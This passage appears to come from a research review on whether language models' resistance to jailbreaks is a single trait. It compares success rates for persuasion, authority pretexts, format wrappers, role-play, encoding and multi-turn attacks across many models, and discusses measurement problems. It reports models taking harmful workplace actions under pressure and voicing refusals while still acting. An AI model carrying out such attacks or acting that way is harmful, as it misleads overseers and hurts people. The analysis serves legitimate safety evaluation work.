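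*Uncovering the Persuasive Fingerprint of LLMs in Jailbreaking Attacks* reports that authority worked best on Gemma and Phi-4, while unity worked best on DeepSeek. The tactics ranked in nearly the same order of effectiveness on Vicuna and Llama 2, but in a very different order on Llama 3. If these differences are larger than chance would produce, persuasion isn't a single weakness. However, they concern the order of tactics within each model, so the same models could still be the weakest against every tactic.

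Results from a medical setting suggest that models may give in at similar rates to different kinds of persuasion. *SycoEval-EM* (2026) had 19 models play an emergency doctor while a simulated patient pressed for care that went against guidelines. Giving in to a patient isn't the same as answering a harmful request, but the pressure is similar. The models gave in 36.1% of the time when the patient appealed to fear, 35.8% when the patient cited other people's experience and 35.4% when the patient simply persisted. After allowing for the tactic and the medical scenario, differences between models accounted for about 64% of the remaining variation.

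That 64% is weaker evidence for a single trait than it looks. The statistical model assumed that each tactic shifts every language model by the same amount on the log-odds scale. The other 36% is the fixed amount of chance variation built into this kind of statistical model, so it doesn't measure whether some language models are especially open to fear. Each language model also had only 15 encounters per tactic. With a true rate of 40%, the standard error would be about 13 points, so a test this small could detect only the largest weaknesses to particular tactics.

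One comparison sets persuasion against a different attack type in models from a single developer. *A Red-Team Study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 Models* (2026) counted a success only when at least four of five judges called the answer harmful. These are the rates for one-shot persuasion and for an adaptive search, in which a program keeps revising its prompt in light of the model's replies:

| Model | Adaptive search | Persuasion |
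|---|---|---|
| Fable 5 | 5.02% | 0.42% |
| Opus 4.8 | 8.52% | 3.00% |
| Fable 5.1 | 8.75% | 7.63% |

The three models rank in the same order in both columns, which would happen by chance one time in six. Opus 4.8 and Fable 5.1 are nearly tied under adaptive search, but persuasion succeeds about two and a half times as often against Fable 5.1. The adaptive search results alone give no reason to expect that gap. Anthropic made both models, so a developer's overall effort doesn't easily explain it.

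Success rates for persuasion also depend unusually heavily on the judge. Nguyen and colleagues scored the same answers with different judges and got an average of 52.7% with one, the highest of their eight attacks, and 6.7% with another. Vicuna had the highest overall success rate of any model under every judge, so comparisons between models may be more reliable than comparisons between attacks.

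### Authority and social pressure at work

"Authority" has two meanings in this research. An attacker can cite someone else's authority, as in "authority endorsement" and "expert endorsement", two of the five persuasion techniques in *SORRY-Bench* (2024). An attacker can also claim to have authority or permission, which is an authority pretext. A model might resist one and not the other, because citing an expert gives a reason to believe something, while claiming permission seems to change what the user is allowed to do.

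*Lumen-bench* (Bonás, Laitz and colleagues, 2026) tested both claimed permission and orders from above. It gave 30 models 21 software tools, such as one for filtering job candidates and one for deleting files, and asked the models to use them for plainly unethical workplace tasks. There were 108 scenarios in five languages, each with no pressure or with one added sentence of pressure. Each version ran under two system prompts, a neutral one and one that told the model to refuse unethical requests, for a total of 194,400 trials. A language model, o4-mini, judged whether the model had pursued the harmful action. In 89% of 83 cases, it agreed with a human on whether the outcome was harmful.

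| Added sentence | Harmful actions, ethical prompt | Harmful actions, neutral prompt |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2.35% | 12.27% |
| Colleagues supposedly do the same | 1.74% | 10.68% |
| Urgent deadline | 2.49% | 14.03% |
| A superior wants it | 3.04% | 14.76% |
| The model has helped before | 3.14% | 15.02% |
| Someone has already approved it | 3.79% | 15.10% |

Claimed approval was slightly more effective than the other kinds of pressure under both system prompts. Under the neutral prompt, the most and least effective kinds were only 4.4 points apart, and the appeal to colleagues was less effective than no pressure. Overall rates of harmful actions varied much more between models, from zero to 46.0%. The operator's instructions also mattered far more than the user's pressure, with harmful actions rising from 2.76% under the ethical prompt to 13.64% under the neutral one.

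Bonás and colleagues report rates for each pressure and for each model, but their main results don't fully break the rates down by both. The overall rates still limit how much some models could vary between pressures. Fourteen of the 30 models acted harmfully in less than 0.9% of trials. Each condition made up a sixth of the trials, so even if all of a model's failures came under one kind of pressure, it would have failed in at most about 5.3% of those trials. Nearly half of the models therefore resisted every kind of pressure in the test, as we would expect if resistance were a single trait. The overall rates don't show whether the weaker models keep the same order under each pressure. Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.3-70B, for example, could swap places.

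Some of the good results could have come from caution or incompetence. To test this, Bonás and colleagues also gave the models legitimate tasks that required the same tools, and the models completed 82.8% of them. Gemini 3.1 Pro completed all 110 of its legitimate tasks and took no harmful actions in the main test, so reluctance to act does not fully explain its record.

Claude Haiku 4.5 took no harmful actions either in 6,480 trials, even when a superior in an office ordered them. But in one of the Wharton experiments, its compliance rose by 60 points when a conversation about steroids appealed to a family tie. Its resistance to social pressure therefore differed greatly between the two tests. The requests differed as well as the tactics, so the contrast doesn't prove that the model has two separate skills.

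A model can also refuse in words and still take the harmful action. Among the trials with a substantive tool call, 8.57% combined a harmful action with a refusal or an ethical objection. A refusal or objection accompanied 137 of Llama 4 Scout's 231 harmful actions. A test based only on the text might have counted some of these trials as successful refusals.

### Formats, role-play and codes

*MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (Maple, Yucel and colleagues, 2026) compared format attacks with several other types. MLCommons is an industry consortium that builds tests for AI systems. Its benchmark put 264 harmful requests on 11 topics to eight open models, both directly and inside jailbreaks, and a set of language models judged the answers. The results cover 11 attacks, each using a single message.

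Direct requests produced unsafe answers 11.08% of the time, and jailbreaks 18.65%. The average hides a wide range:

| Attack category | Unsafe answers |
|---|---|
| Role-play and templates | 35.7% |
| Wrappers and schemas | 32.8% |
| Encoding, direct override and two kinds of small changes to the text | 12.0–14.9% |

"Wrappers and schemas", which are roughly format attacks, worked nearly as well as role-play, while the attacks in the last row did little better than asking directly. Maple and colleagues suggest that making the request seem legitimate, or giving the model a structure to fill in, works better than disguising the text. They also note that the low rate for encoding may partly reflect models failing to read the encoded text rather than refusing.

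These figures measure the strength of the attacks. They don't show whether the models weakest against role-play were also weakest against wrappers, because the published results give averages by model and by attack category separately. The averages by model show a split by size. The three smaller models gave unsafe answers about 21 points more often under attack than when asked directly. The overall rise was 7.57 points, so the rise for the five larger models must average about zero. Three of them (Gemma 4 31B, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Kimi K2.6) gave fewer unsafe answers under attack. The judge wrongly flagged 37.9% of safe answers, so small differences between models mean little.

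A model can do better under attack if it recognises the jailbreak and refuses without considering the request inside. This seems to have happened in an older group of models in *CASCADE Against Jailbreaks* (2026). The middle column below averages three attacks that dictate the style of the answer, and the last column is for one famous role-play template. All rates are for one try.

| Model | Plain request | Output-style attacks | Role-play template |
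|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna | 30.2% | 73.4% | 55.6% |
| GPT-3.5 | 31.2% | 67.6% | 10.8% |
| Llama 3 | 7.6% | 14.3% | 30.8% |
| GPT-4o | 4.6% | 11.6% | 0.0% |
| Llama 2 | 3.2% | 6.1% | 3.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 3.0% | 1.7% | 0.2% |

Vicuna is the weakest model against both types of attack, and Claude Sonnet 4 is the strongest or close to it on both, but GPT-3.5 and Llama 3 swap places. Role-play succeeded less often than plain requests against GPT-3.5 (10.8% compared with 31.2%) and, by smaller margins, against GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4. OpenAI and Anthropic had probably trained their models against this template or something close to it. If so, the last column partly measures whether a developer knew about one popular jailbreak, and the models might rank differently against a new role-play attack.

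*Jailbreak Foundry* (2026) rebuilt 30 published jailbreaks, with more than one for each attack type, and ran them against ten models. GPT-4o judged all the results. The models differed a lot in general resistance. Every attack succeeded against GPT-3.5 Turbo at least half of the time, with an average success rate of 78.8%. The average against GPT-OSS-120B was 9.1%, and half of the attacks never succeeded.

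The stronger models' vulnerability varied widely by attack. The average attack success rate against GPT-5.1 was 29.5%, but six attacks never worked and another worked 94% of the time. Attacks that wrapped the request in code, a query or a structured document succeeded against it 65.2% of the time, compared with 26.0% for those that obscured the wording. The same wrappers almost never worked on GPT-OSS-120B (2.1%), but an attack that hid the request behind several decoding steps worked 82% of the time. *Jailbreak Foundry* suggests that OpenAI trained GPT-5.1 to handle structured requests well for commercial use, which would also give attackers more to exploit.

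This is not good evidence for separate skills because, as in the invented example, the two models keep their order. GPT-OSS-120B's average for obscured wording isn't given separately, but its overall average and the other reported figures put it between about 7% and 20%. That is below GPT-5.1's 26.0%, so GPT-5.1 is weaker against both types.

GPT-5.1 and GPT-4 do change places when the attacks are grouped by method of search:

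| Model | Many random variants | Revision in light of the model's replies |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 45.0% | 71.5% |
| GPT-5.1 | 50.9% | 26.8% |

The reversal is based on very few attacks. Five of the 30 relied on random variants, and two of those five were versions of one method that mixes the harmful task with another. These two succeeded against GPT-5.1 90% and 94% of the time, so the other three must average about 24%. Only three attacks used structured wrappers. With so few attacks of each type, one especially effective method can look like a weakness to the whole type.

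### One message or a whole conversation

Cisco's comparison of single-turn and multi-turn attacks comes closest to a proper test of whether models keep their rank from one attack type to the other. Cisco sells security products for AI systems, so it has an interest in finding that ordinary safety tests aren't enough. In *Proprietary Problems*, Conley and Chang (2026) tested 15 closed models with 2,006 single prompts each and a total of 6,986 multi-turn attacks, in which the attacker could adapt to the model's replies. They used Cisco's existing labels for which attacks had succeeded.

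Conley and Chang conclude that success with single prompts is not a proxy for success in conversations. The report's text allows exact pairs of rates for nine of the models:

| Model | Single prompt | Conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Nova Micro (Amazon) | 64.9% | 30.9% |
| Nova Lite (Amazon) | 63.6% | 28.9% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast, reasoning off (xAI) | 34.2% | 88.3% |
| Nova 2 Lite (Amazon) | 34.1% | 7.9% |
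| Grok 4.1 Fast, reasoning on (xAI) | 24.0% | 43.5% |
| Gemini 3 Pro (Google) | 18.1% | 73.4% |
| GPT-5.2 (OpenAI) | 4.7% | 23.5% |
| GPT-5.4 (OpenAI) | 2.7% | 24.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 (Anthropic) | 2.2% | 11.2% |

Conley and Chang don't report a rank correlation, but these figures are enough to calculate one. If d is the difference between a model's two ranks and n is the number of models, then

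ρ = 1 − 6Σd² / [n(n² − 1)]

For the nine models, Σd² is 72, which gives ρ = 0.40. An approximate 95% interval runs from −0.38 to 0.85, so the data are compatible with anything from a moderate negative correlation to a very strong positive one.

The nine models are also a biased selection. They include all eight that Conley and Chang flagged because their two rates differed by more than 15 points, so they probably make the two tests look less alike than they are. The single-prompt rates of the other six models are known roughly. All the Claude models had rates between 2.2% and 3.6%, and the rates for the two small versions of GPT-5.4 must be within 15 points of their conversation rates, which were just over 12%. Whatever the exact figures are, ρ for all 15 models must be between about 0.3 and 0.7, though this range doesn't account for chance in which models Cisco tested.

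Most of the disagreement comes from Amazon's three Nova models. Without them, ρ for the remaining six models rises to 0.89, though this does not establish a correlation because the Nova models were excluded after the results were known. The other developers' models stay in roughly the same order for single prompts and conversations. Amazon's models rank in the middle or better in conversations, but all except Nova 2 Lite are by far the weakest against single prompts.

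Conley and Chang don't explain the Nova results. The smaller models may lose track of a long conversation, as the least capable models did in earlier tests of multi-turn pressure. The results may also differ because the two tests used different requests. Hate speech, profanity and specialised advice had the highest success rates among single prompts, while the conversation categories included murder, bomb threats and attempts to extract the system prompt. If Amazon is lenient about profanity, its models would look weak in the single-prompt test for a reason unrelated to the number of turns. A fairer comparison would give each model the same requests both as single prompts and in conversations.

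The conversations also used five different strategies. Averaged over all the models, gradual escalation succeeded least often (20.0%) and role-play most often (29.9%). Within each strategy, the success rates against the most and least vulnerable models differed by 80 to 89 percentage points. Grok 4.1 Fast without reasoning did badly against all five. As in the tests of workplace pressure, the model mattered much more than the tactic, at least for the models at the extremes.

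Grok allows a more controlled comparison, because xAI offers the same model with reasoning on or off. Turning reasoning on made the model more resistant to both single prompts and attacks in conversations, but by very different amounts. The success rate fell from 34.2% to 24.0% for single prompts and from 88.3% to 43.5% for attacks in conversations. Reasoning doesn't always help. In *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs*, Latif, Dailey and colleagues (2026) found that switching it on raised the share of unsafe final answers in all four sizes of Qwen3 they tested, for example from 31.7% to 40.8% in the 1.7-billion-parameter version.

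### Jailbreaks that work on several models

People often say a jailbreak "transfers" when a prompt that breaks one model also breaks another. In *Jailbreak Strength and Model Similarity Predict Transferability*, Angell, Brinkmann and He (2025) studied this in 20 open models from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families, with 0.5 to 70 billion parameters. They combined 33 jailbreak methods with 313 harmful requests to make 10,329 prompts, and collected ten answers to each prompt from every model. A language model scored each answer from 0 to 1 for how helpful it was to someone with harmful aims.

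Angell and colleagues took a prompt's average score as its strength against a model, and counted the prompt as a success if its best score reached 0.5. For each pair of models, they measured how well strength against one predicted success against the other. They also used 10,000 harmless prompts to measure how similar the two models' internal representations are. For each of these prompts, they listed the 100 others that each model represents most similarly to it, and measured how much the two lists overlapped. Transfer was always good between models with similar representations, but it varied between dissimilar ones.

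To test whether similarity causes transfer, Angell and colleagues trained one model to imitate another's answers to 52,000 harmless instructions. They mixed in some of the imitating model's own refusals to preserve its safety training. Afterwards the two models were more similar internally, and jailbreaks transferred better between them. Two models can therefore come to share weaknesses without sharing any safety training, because one has learned from the other's ordinary answers. Many open models have learned from other models in this way, which is another reason not to treat them as independent data points in a correlation.

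*Jailbreak Transferability Emerges from Shared Representations*, the conference version of the study, reports that jailbreaks giving the model a persona transfer far more often than ciphers do. It attributes this to natural-language attacks exploiting something the models have in common, while ciphers depend on quirks of a particular model. Differences in ability could also contribute, since the smallest models probably can't read the ciphers.

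Transfer between models is evidence that the same prompts break many models, but it is very weak evidence on whether models that resist one attack type also resist another. Suppose the same 70% of persona prompts break every model. Transfer is perfect, but the success rate doesn't vary between models, so it can't correlate with their success rates on other attack types. Now suppose each model fails on a different set of ciphers. Transfer is poor, but the models that fail on the most ciphers could still be the ones that fail on the most persona prompts.

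The contrast between personas and ciphers suggests that their difficulty has different sources. If so, a few persona prompts should be enough to learn something about most models, but a test of encoding attacks needs many different codes. Otherwise, a model may pass only because the testers missed the codes it is weak against.

### The missing factor analysis

No published factor analysis appears to use attack types as its variables. The closest is Ai2's analysis of 16 benchmarks, in which two sets of jailbreaks, one made up of role-play, depended on the same safety trait as HarmBench. It had no separate scores for persuasion, authority pretexts or format attacks.

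In *Jailbreak susceptibility prediction and mitigation via the behavioral geometry of models*, Helm, Liu and Yang (2026) collected answers to 2,622 prompts from 82 models by 24 providers and turned each answer into a list of numbers that represents its meaning. These numbers place models that give similar answers near each other. Helm and colleagues used a model's five nearest neighbours to predict how often jailbreaks would succeed against it.

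A map of the models built from their answers on one harm topic helped to predict attack success rates on all the others, and a map built from harmless prompts did about as well as one built from a typical harmful topic. Helm and colleagues conclude that the map captures a model's general posture more than its weakness on a particular topic. With about 50 prompts and their best method, they could identify the most vulnerable quarter of models quite accurately.

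This supports a general factor, but the maps differed by topic and not by attack type. It is also unclear what the factor is, because harmless prompts work so well. Models from the same developer, or models trained on each other's answers, will tend to respond alike to harmless questions and to have similar safety training, so the method could succeed without measuring any skill at recognising harm. The method usually beat a simpler prediction based on the average of the same developer's other models, so the developer's identity isn't the whole explanation.

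The same method would work with attack types in place of topics. Researchers could build a map from answers to persuasive prompts and check whether it predicts success rates for format attacks. They could also run an ordinary factor analysis on SORRY-Bench, which has offered 20 rewordings of its base requests since 2024, including persuasion techniques, role-play, encoded text and translations. Because the base requests stay the same, differences in results between rewordings couldn't come from the harm topic, as they might in Cisco's data.

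Such a study would need far more models than most of the studies above used. If the true rank correlation between two attack types were 0.40, nine models would typically give an interval from about −0.4 to 0.85, and even 50 independent models would narrow it only to about 0.13 to 0.62. The study would also need several different attacks of each type. Otherwise, a factor for "format attacks" might only reflect which developers had already seen one template.

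## Measurement errors that hide or imitate separate traits

Testing more models makes a study's results depend less on which models it happens to include, but it doesn't correct errors in the scores. Some of these errors lower the correlations between attack types, making a single trait look like several, while others raise them, making separate traits look like one.

### Noise

A model that refuses a harmful request once may comply with it the next time. Nguyen and colleagues sent 50 harmful requests to Llama 2 without any jailbreak. With one response per request, the rubric judge counted no successes. With 100 responses per request, the same judge counted at least one success for half of the requests.

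Researchers often set the temperature to zero to remove this randomness, so that the model always chooses the most likely next word, but some variation remains. Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026), in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, reran 700 prompts this way and got a different answer for 6.3% of them, because tiny differences in the arithmetic can change which of two almost equally likely words is chosen.

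Noise weakens correlations. The psychologist Charles Spearman worked out by how much in 1904:

observed correlation = true correlation × √(R₁R₂)

The observed correlation between two scores is the true correlation multiplied by √(R₁R₂), where R₁ and R₂ are the scores' reliabilities, meaning the correlation each would have with a repeat of itself. Suppose resistance to persuasion and resistance to encoding have a true correlation of 0.8, and their scores have reliabilities of 0.5 and 0.6. The observed correlation would be 0.8 × √0.3 ≈ 0.44, and a researcher who did not correct for reliability might report two mostly separate skills.

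Averaging over repeated answers makes scores more reliable. A score based on k answers per prompt has reliability kR / (1 + (k − 1)R), where R is the reliability of a score based on one answer per prompt. This formula assumes that all the noise comes from randomness in the answers. With ten answers per prompt, the reliabilities of 0.5 and 0.6 rise to 0.91 and 0.94, and the observed correlation rises to 0.74.

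Zhang and colleagues ran a simulation to decide how many answers to collect per prompt. They generated safe or unsafe answers from a single known trait and measured how much of the variance the first principal component explained. It explained 24% with one answer per prompt, 73% with ten and over 85% with thirty. A first factor that explains little of the variance in single answers is therefore weak evidence of further traits, since the rest may be noise. A real second trait would make a group of scores correlate more strongly with one another than the first factor predicts, whereas noise affects each score separately.

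Fonseca Rivera and colleagues collected only one answer per prompt, at temperature zero. But each of their eight benchmark scores is based on at least 200 prompts, so most of the noise should average out, and noise probably doesn't explain why they found more than one factor.

Researchers can also reverse Spearman's formula to correct a correlation for unreliability, but the result depends on how accurate the reliability estimates are. When Alotaibi and Ahmed did this for 21 pairs of safeguards, eight results exceeded 1, the maximum possible for a correlation.

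### Ceilings

Some tests are too easy to show differences between models. Spagliardi and colleagues analysed the scores of 77 models on Anthropic Red Team, a benchmark of 1,000 hostile dialogues written by people. Sixty-seven of the models scored above 95%, which leaves little variation to correlate with anything else.

Suppose 77 models are spread evenly along one trait, and two tests measure that trait without noise. One test gives every model a different score, while the other separates only the weakest ten and gives the rest the same score. The correlation between the tests is then only about 0.52, although both measure the same trait.

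Item response theory can spread the top models out again. Spagliardi and colleagues' estimates for the 67 models run from 1.19 to 6.06, so models that passed 95.7% and 99.9% of the prompts could be almost five units apart. But the estimates near the top are imprecise. The standard error of a model's trait is roughly 1 / √Σa²P(1 − P), summed over all the prompts, so a prompt that the model almost always passes adds little information. If every prompt had a discrimination of 1, the standard error would be about 0.16 for a model that passed 95.7% of the 1,000 prompts and about 1.0 for a model that failed only one. Harder requests would improve these estimates more than a better statistical model would.

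### Judges

Suppose a judge recognises a share s of harmful answers and wrongly flags a share f of safe ones. If the true success rate is p, the judge will report

observed rate = sp + f(1 − p)

If s and f are the same for every model, they change the level of the scores but not the correlations, apart from adding some noise. The huge gap between phrase matching and the rubric on Nguyen and colleagues' translated requests could in principle have left the ranking of models unchanged. Judges distort correlations when their errors differ from model to model. This seems to have happened with another attack in the same study, which repeatedly rephrased the request:

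| Judge | Llama 2 | Vicuna | Qwen3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phrase matching | 66% | 98% | 100% |
| Trained classifier | 4% | 34% | 8% |
| Rubric | 0% | 64% | 4% |

Qwen3 looks as weak as Vicuna with phrase matching but almost as strong as Llama 2 with the rubric. A researcher who used phrase matching for this attack and the rubric for the others could easily conclude that Qwen3 had a special weakness to rephrasing.

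*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) compared four automated judges with human labels for 6,642 answers from four models and five attack methods. On a sample with equal numbers of harmful and harmless answers, one judge correctly labelled 45% of Llama 3.1 8B's answers to plain requests and 58% of a larger Gemma model's. Guessing would have been right 50% of the time. The judges also often made the same mistakes. On answers that all the other judges got wrong, one judge's accuracy fell from 54% to 17%, so agreement between judges doesn't show that they are right.

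These figures understate how well judges usually perform. The labelled set contained only answers that another automated judge had already scored as harmful, so it left out the many obvious refusals. Judges do much better on plain requests. When Zhang and colleagues rescored three models' answers with Claude Sonnet 4.5 in place of GPT-5.2, the share of answers scored unsafe rose from 28.8% to 32.7% for a Grok model, from 6.6% to 9.7% for GPT-4o mini and from 2.8% to 3.6% for a DeepSeek model, but the models' order did not change.

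A judge can also refuse to grade an answer. In Alotaibi and Ahmed's experiments, the main judge declined to grade 240 of 8,003 answers, and a second judge found 167 of those harmful. Treating the ungraded answers as safe would have made the weaker safeguards look 7 to 9 points better than they were.

Judge errors can also raise correlations if a judge keeps mistaking one model's way of declining for compliance. Phrase matching may have had this effect for AdvBench and Health-ORSC.

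### Easy requests

Alotaibi and Ahmed's main experiment shows how separate defences can appear to share a weakness. They tested seven safeguards, one at a time, on Vicuna-7B, an old open model with weak safety training. The safeguards included a filter for unusual text, a system prompt that encourages refusal, and a second language model that screens requests and answers. They used an automated search to try to get 100 harmful requests past each safeguard. For each pair of safeguards, they then calculated the correlation between which requests got past one and which got past the other.

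Excluding the screening model, which blocked nearly everything, the 15 pairs of safeguards had correlations between 0.488 and 0.646. Alotaibi and Ahmed also ran the same attack search three times with no safeguard, and the results correlated at 0.620 on average. The highest correlation between two safeguards exceeded this average by only 0.026, while the three correlations behind the average differed by up to 0.094. Two different safeguards therefore failed on the same requests about as often as two runs of the search succeeded on the same requests with no safeguard, so the correlations between safeguards are not strong evidence of a shared weakness.

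Much of this agreement arises because some requests get past safeguards more easily than others. Suppose that half of the requests get past any safeguard 90% of the time and the other half 10% of the time, and that two safeguards fail independently on each request. Each safeguard fails on 50% of all requests, so both would fail on 25% if all requests were equally difficult. Instead, both fail on 41%, and the correlation between their failures is (0.41 − 0.25) / 0.25 = 0.64. The correlation is zero within the easy half and within the hard half.

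When Alotaibi and Ahmed controlled for how often each request succeeded against the unprotected model, the average correlation fell by 71%, from 0.585 to 0.171. The drop was only 34% on Llama 2, which refuses more readily.

The same thing could happen in a study of attack types on a single model. Persuasion and encoding might succeed on many of the same requests because the model's safeguards are weak on some topics, even if the two attacks exploit different weaknesses. Correlations across models are less prone to this error, because a request that is equally easy for every model raises all their scores by about the same amount, which doesn't affect the correlation. This no longer holds if the models receive different requests, for instance because one developer's filter blocks some of them.

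Safeguards and attacks that have little or no effect also look alike. Two of the seven safeguards blocked none of 800 attack prompts, so they failed on the same prompts and had a correlation of 1.000. Similarly, two attack types that are barely more effective than the plain request will correlate across models, because both mostly measure how each model responds to the plain request. The encoding attacks in the MLCommons benchmark are weak enough for this to be a risk.

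The screening model shows the opposite problem, in which a large gap between attack success rates can make related defences look nearly independent. Its correlation with the text filter was only 0.110, but that is about the highest value possible when 3% of attempts get past the screening model and 72% get past the filter. The correlation would be no higher even if every request that beat the screening model also beat the filter.

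### Related models

*Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* compared copies of the same base model given the same safety training with different random seeds. The copies' non-refusal rates correlated at 0.984 across prompts, so testing a second copy adds almost no information.

Including related models can also create a correlation between attack types. Suppose a careful developer and a careless one each make ten models. The success rates of persuasion and encoding attacks both average 10% for the careful developer's models and 30% for the careless one's. Within each group, the two rates are uncorrelated and each has a standard deviation of 5 points. The variance between developers is 100 and the variance within them is 25, so the correlation across all 20 models is 100 / 125 = 0.8. This correlation comes entirely from the difference between the two developers,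 even though the sample contains 20 models.

One check is to repeat the analysis, leaving out one developer's models each time. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report--Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026) did this for 17 developers to see whether its five factors depended on any one of them. *A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology* (2025) suggests using statistical models that account for grouped data. It also suggests resampling whole language models instead of single answers, but only as a supplementary check when there are few groups.

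Researchers may not know which models are related. *Independence Tests for Language Models* (2025) describes tests that compare two models' weights. These tests indicated that a leaked Mistral model was not independent of Llama 2 70B. Researchers cannot use them on closed models, whose weights are secret.

*Do Psychometric Tests Work for Large Language Models?* (2025) avoids factor analysis altogether, on the grounds that language models don't meet its assumptions. This seems too strict for a study with enough unrelated models, but few studies have them.

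### A sound study of attack types

A study that avoided these errors would put every harmful request to every model, both plainly and in each attack type, and keep the test format the same throughout. Researchers could then fit a model of this form:

log-odds of success = model + request + attack type + (model × attack type)

The first three terms account for how weak each model is in general, how easy each request is and how strong each attack is. The last term is a model's extra weakness or strength against one attack type. If refusal is a single trait, this term should be close to zero or depend only on the model's general weakness.

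Success rates can vary so much between versions of one attack that each attack type needs to be tested with several. *Single-Configuration Attack Success Rate Is Not Enough* (2026) cites an attack that hides requests in program code. Against Claude 2, it succeeded 24% of the time with one programming language and 74% with another. The number of tries and how they are organised can matter just as much. In one comparison by Nguyen and colleagues, rephrasing succeeded 64% of the time and a fictional-scenario attack 32%. When they changed both the number of tries and how the search was organised, rephrasing succeeded 16% of the time and the fictional scenario 66%.

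Besides collecting several answers to each prompt, researchers should run any attack that involves a search at least three times. They could then compare the correlation between persuasion and encoding attacks with the correlation between two runs of persuasion. Two runs may not be enough. On Llama 2, Alotaibi and Ahmed's first two runs without a safeguard correlated at 0.504, and no pair of safeguards correlated more strongly. A third run lowered the average correlation between runs to 0.304, and eight pairs of safeguards then exceeded it.

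The study also needs harmless requests in the same disguises, to separate skill from caution. The tests are informative only if attacks sometimes succeed and the models answer at least some of the harmless requests, which a small pilot can check.

People should check a sample of answers for every combination of model and attack type, including answers the judge scored as safe, without knowing which model wrote them. In Alotaibi and Ahmed's sample, which consisted mostly of difficult cases, the human annotator agreed with 85% of the judge's harmful verdicts, but the judge caught only 69% of the answers the annotator considered harmful.

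The study would test 50 models that don't share a base model on 100 harmful and 100 harmless requests. Each request would appear in 19 forms: the plain request and three versions of each of six attack types. With ten answers to every prompt, the study would need 1.9 million answers, about as many as Zhang and colleagues collected. Multi-turn conversations would cost more, but finding 50 unrelated models would probably be harder than paying for the answers.

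## How a model's weak points depend on its training run

A model's attack success rate measures how often it fails to refuse across all prompts. Breaking that rate down by prompt gives the model's vulnerability profile, which shows where it is weak. If refusal were a single trait, two models with the same attack success rate should have nearly the same profile.

Profiles of models from different developers are hard to interpret because the models differ in data, size and safety training. In *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*, Chang, Kuo and colleagues avoid this problem by comparing models that differ only in chance events during training.

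### 150 related models

The study started with models from DataDecide, a public collection of models pretrained on 25 data recipes. Each recipe is a source of text with particular rules for filtering and mixing it. One, for example, is a large mixed collection without its Reddit posts. For each recipe, DataDecide has three 1-billion-parameter models that differ only in their random seed, a number that determines a model's initial weights and the order in which it reads the text.

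Chang and colleagues gave each of these 75 models the same safety training twice, with seeds that changed only the order of the training examples. They collected 20 answers from each of the resulting 150 models to each of 3,212 jailbreak prompts, and used a classifier to label the refusals. Then they correlated the profiles of every pair of models and corrected the correlations for noise.

| | Same pretraining run | Different runs, same data | Different data |
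|---|---|---|---|
| Correlation between profiles | 0.984 | 0.811 | 0.779 |
| Correlation between rankings of attack templates | 0.980 | 0.741 | 0.713 |
| Chance that a prompt that works at least 90% of the time on one model also does so on the other | 75.0% | 60.9% | 58.7% |
| Chance that a template's lead of 10–20 points over another on one model is reversed on the other | 2.2% | 25.3% | 26.6% |

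A new pretraining run lowers the correlation between profiles by 0.173, and changing the data as well lowers it by only another 0.032. Chang and colleagues had predicted that the data would matter at least as much as the run. For all 25 recipes, pairs from the same run were the most alike, followed by pairs from different runs on the same data, then pairs from different runs on different data. The least similar pair from a single run had a correlation of 0.966, compared with 0.857 for the most similar pair from different runs on the same data.

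The small effect of the data may partly reflect how similar the recipes are. One recipe kept only the 3% of documents that a filter for educational text rated highest, and its models correlated at just 0.647 with those trained on other data. For that recipe, changing the data mattered nearly as much as changing the run.

The templates in the table are 91 ready-made jailbreaks. In 67% of pairs of models from the same training run, the same template worked best on both models. For pairs from different runs on the same data, the figure was only 27%. Some of this disagreement between models is noise, since each template's success rate comes from only 5 to 24 prompts.

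Studies of attack types often report that the most effective attack differs between developers' models. For example, appeals to authority worked best on Gemma and appeals to unity worked best on DeepSeek. Such a difference between a single pair of models is weak evidence that their developers taught them different skills, because two of these small models can easily differ in the same way even with the same data and the same safety training.

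A profile is also distinctive enough to identify which pretraining run a model came from. Chang and colleagues took one model from each of the 75 runs and looked for the closest profile among the runs' other models. They found the right run every time, and 98% of the time when they used only 50 random prompts. When they tried to identify the data recipe of models from a run they had held out, they were right for 24 of 50.

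### Repeating a run with the same seed

A developer can't reproduce a model's weaknesses by repeating its training with the same seed. Chang and colleagues pretrained one of the models twice more from the same starting weights, with the same text in the same order. In short test runs of this kind, the weights differed after the first step, probably because graphics processors don't always add numbers in the same order, which changes the rounding.

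After safety training, the profiles of models trained on the same data recipe correlated on average at 0.985 within a single run, 0.844 across runs with the same seed, and 0.814 across runs with different seeds. Sharing only the initial weights, or only the order of the text, made no detectable difference. A model's profile therefore depends on the particular run, including chance events that nobody chose or recorded.

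### Strong templates and easy requests

As in the comparison of safeguards, some of the agreement comes from easy requests, and here strong templates add to it. To remove both effects, Chang and colleagues used 1,212 prompts that each put one of 300 harmful requests into one of the 91 templates. For every model separately, they fitted

non-refusal rate = average + template effect + request effect + remainder

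Suppose a model answers 50% of these prompts on average, a certain template raises that rate by 20 points, and a certain request lowers it by 10. The model should then answer that request in that template 60% of the time. If it answers 85% of the time, the remainder of +25 points comes from combining the two.

| Correlation between models | Same run | Different runs, same data | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
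| Full non-refusal rates | 0.98 | 0.77 | 0.210 |
| Remainders only | 0.95 | 0.42 | 0.525 |

The gap grows because the correlation between models from different runs falls by nearly half, while the correlation between models from the same run hardly changes. Much of the agreement between different runs therefore came from templates and requests that affect most models in similar ways. Models from the same run are also vulnerable to the same unusual combinations of template and request.

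The figure of 0.525 applies only to the remainder, which is just part of the variation between prompts, so the rise from 0.210 doesn't mean that the run matters two and a half times as much as it first seemed.

### Shared and individual weaknesses

If the influences on a profile are additive and all profiles vary equally, the correlation between two models' full profiles is the share of variance they have in common. By this rough estimate, about 78% of the variance in a profile is common to all 150 models, 3% depends on the data, 17% on the pretraining run and 2% on the seed used in safety training.

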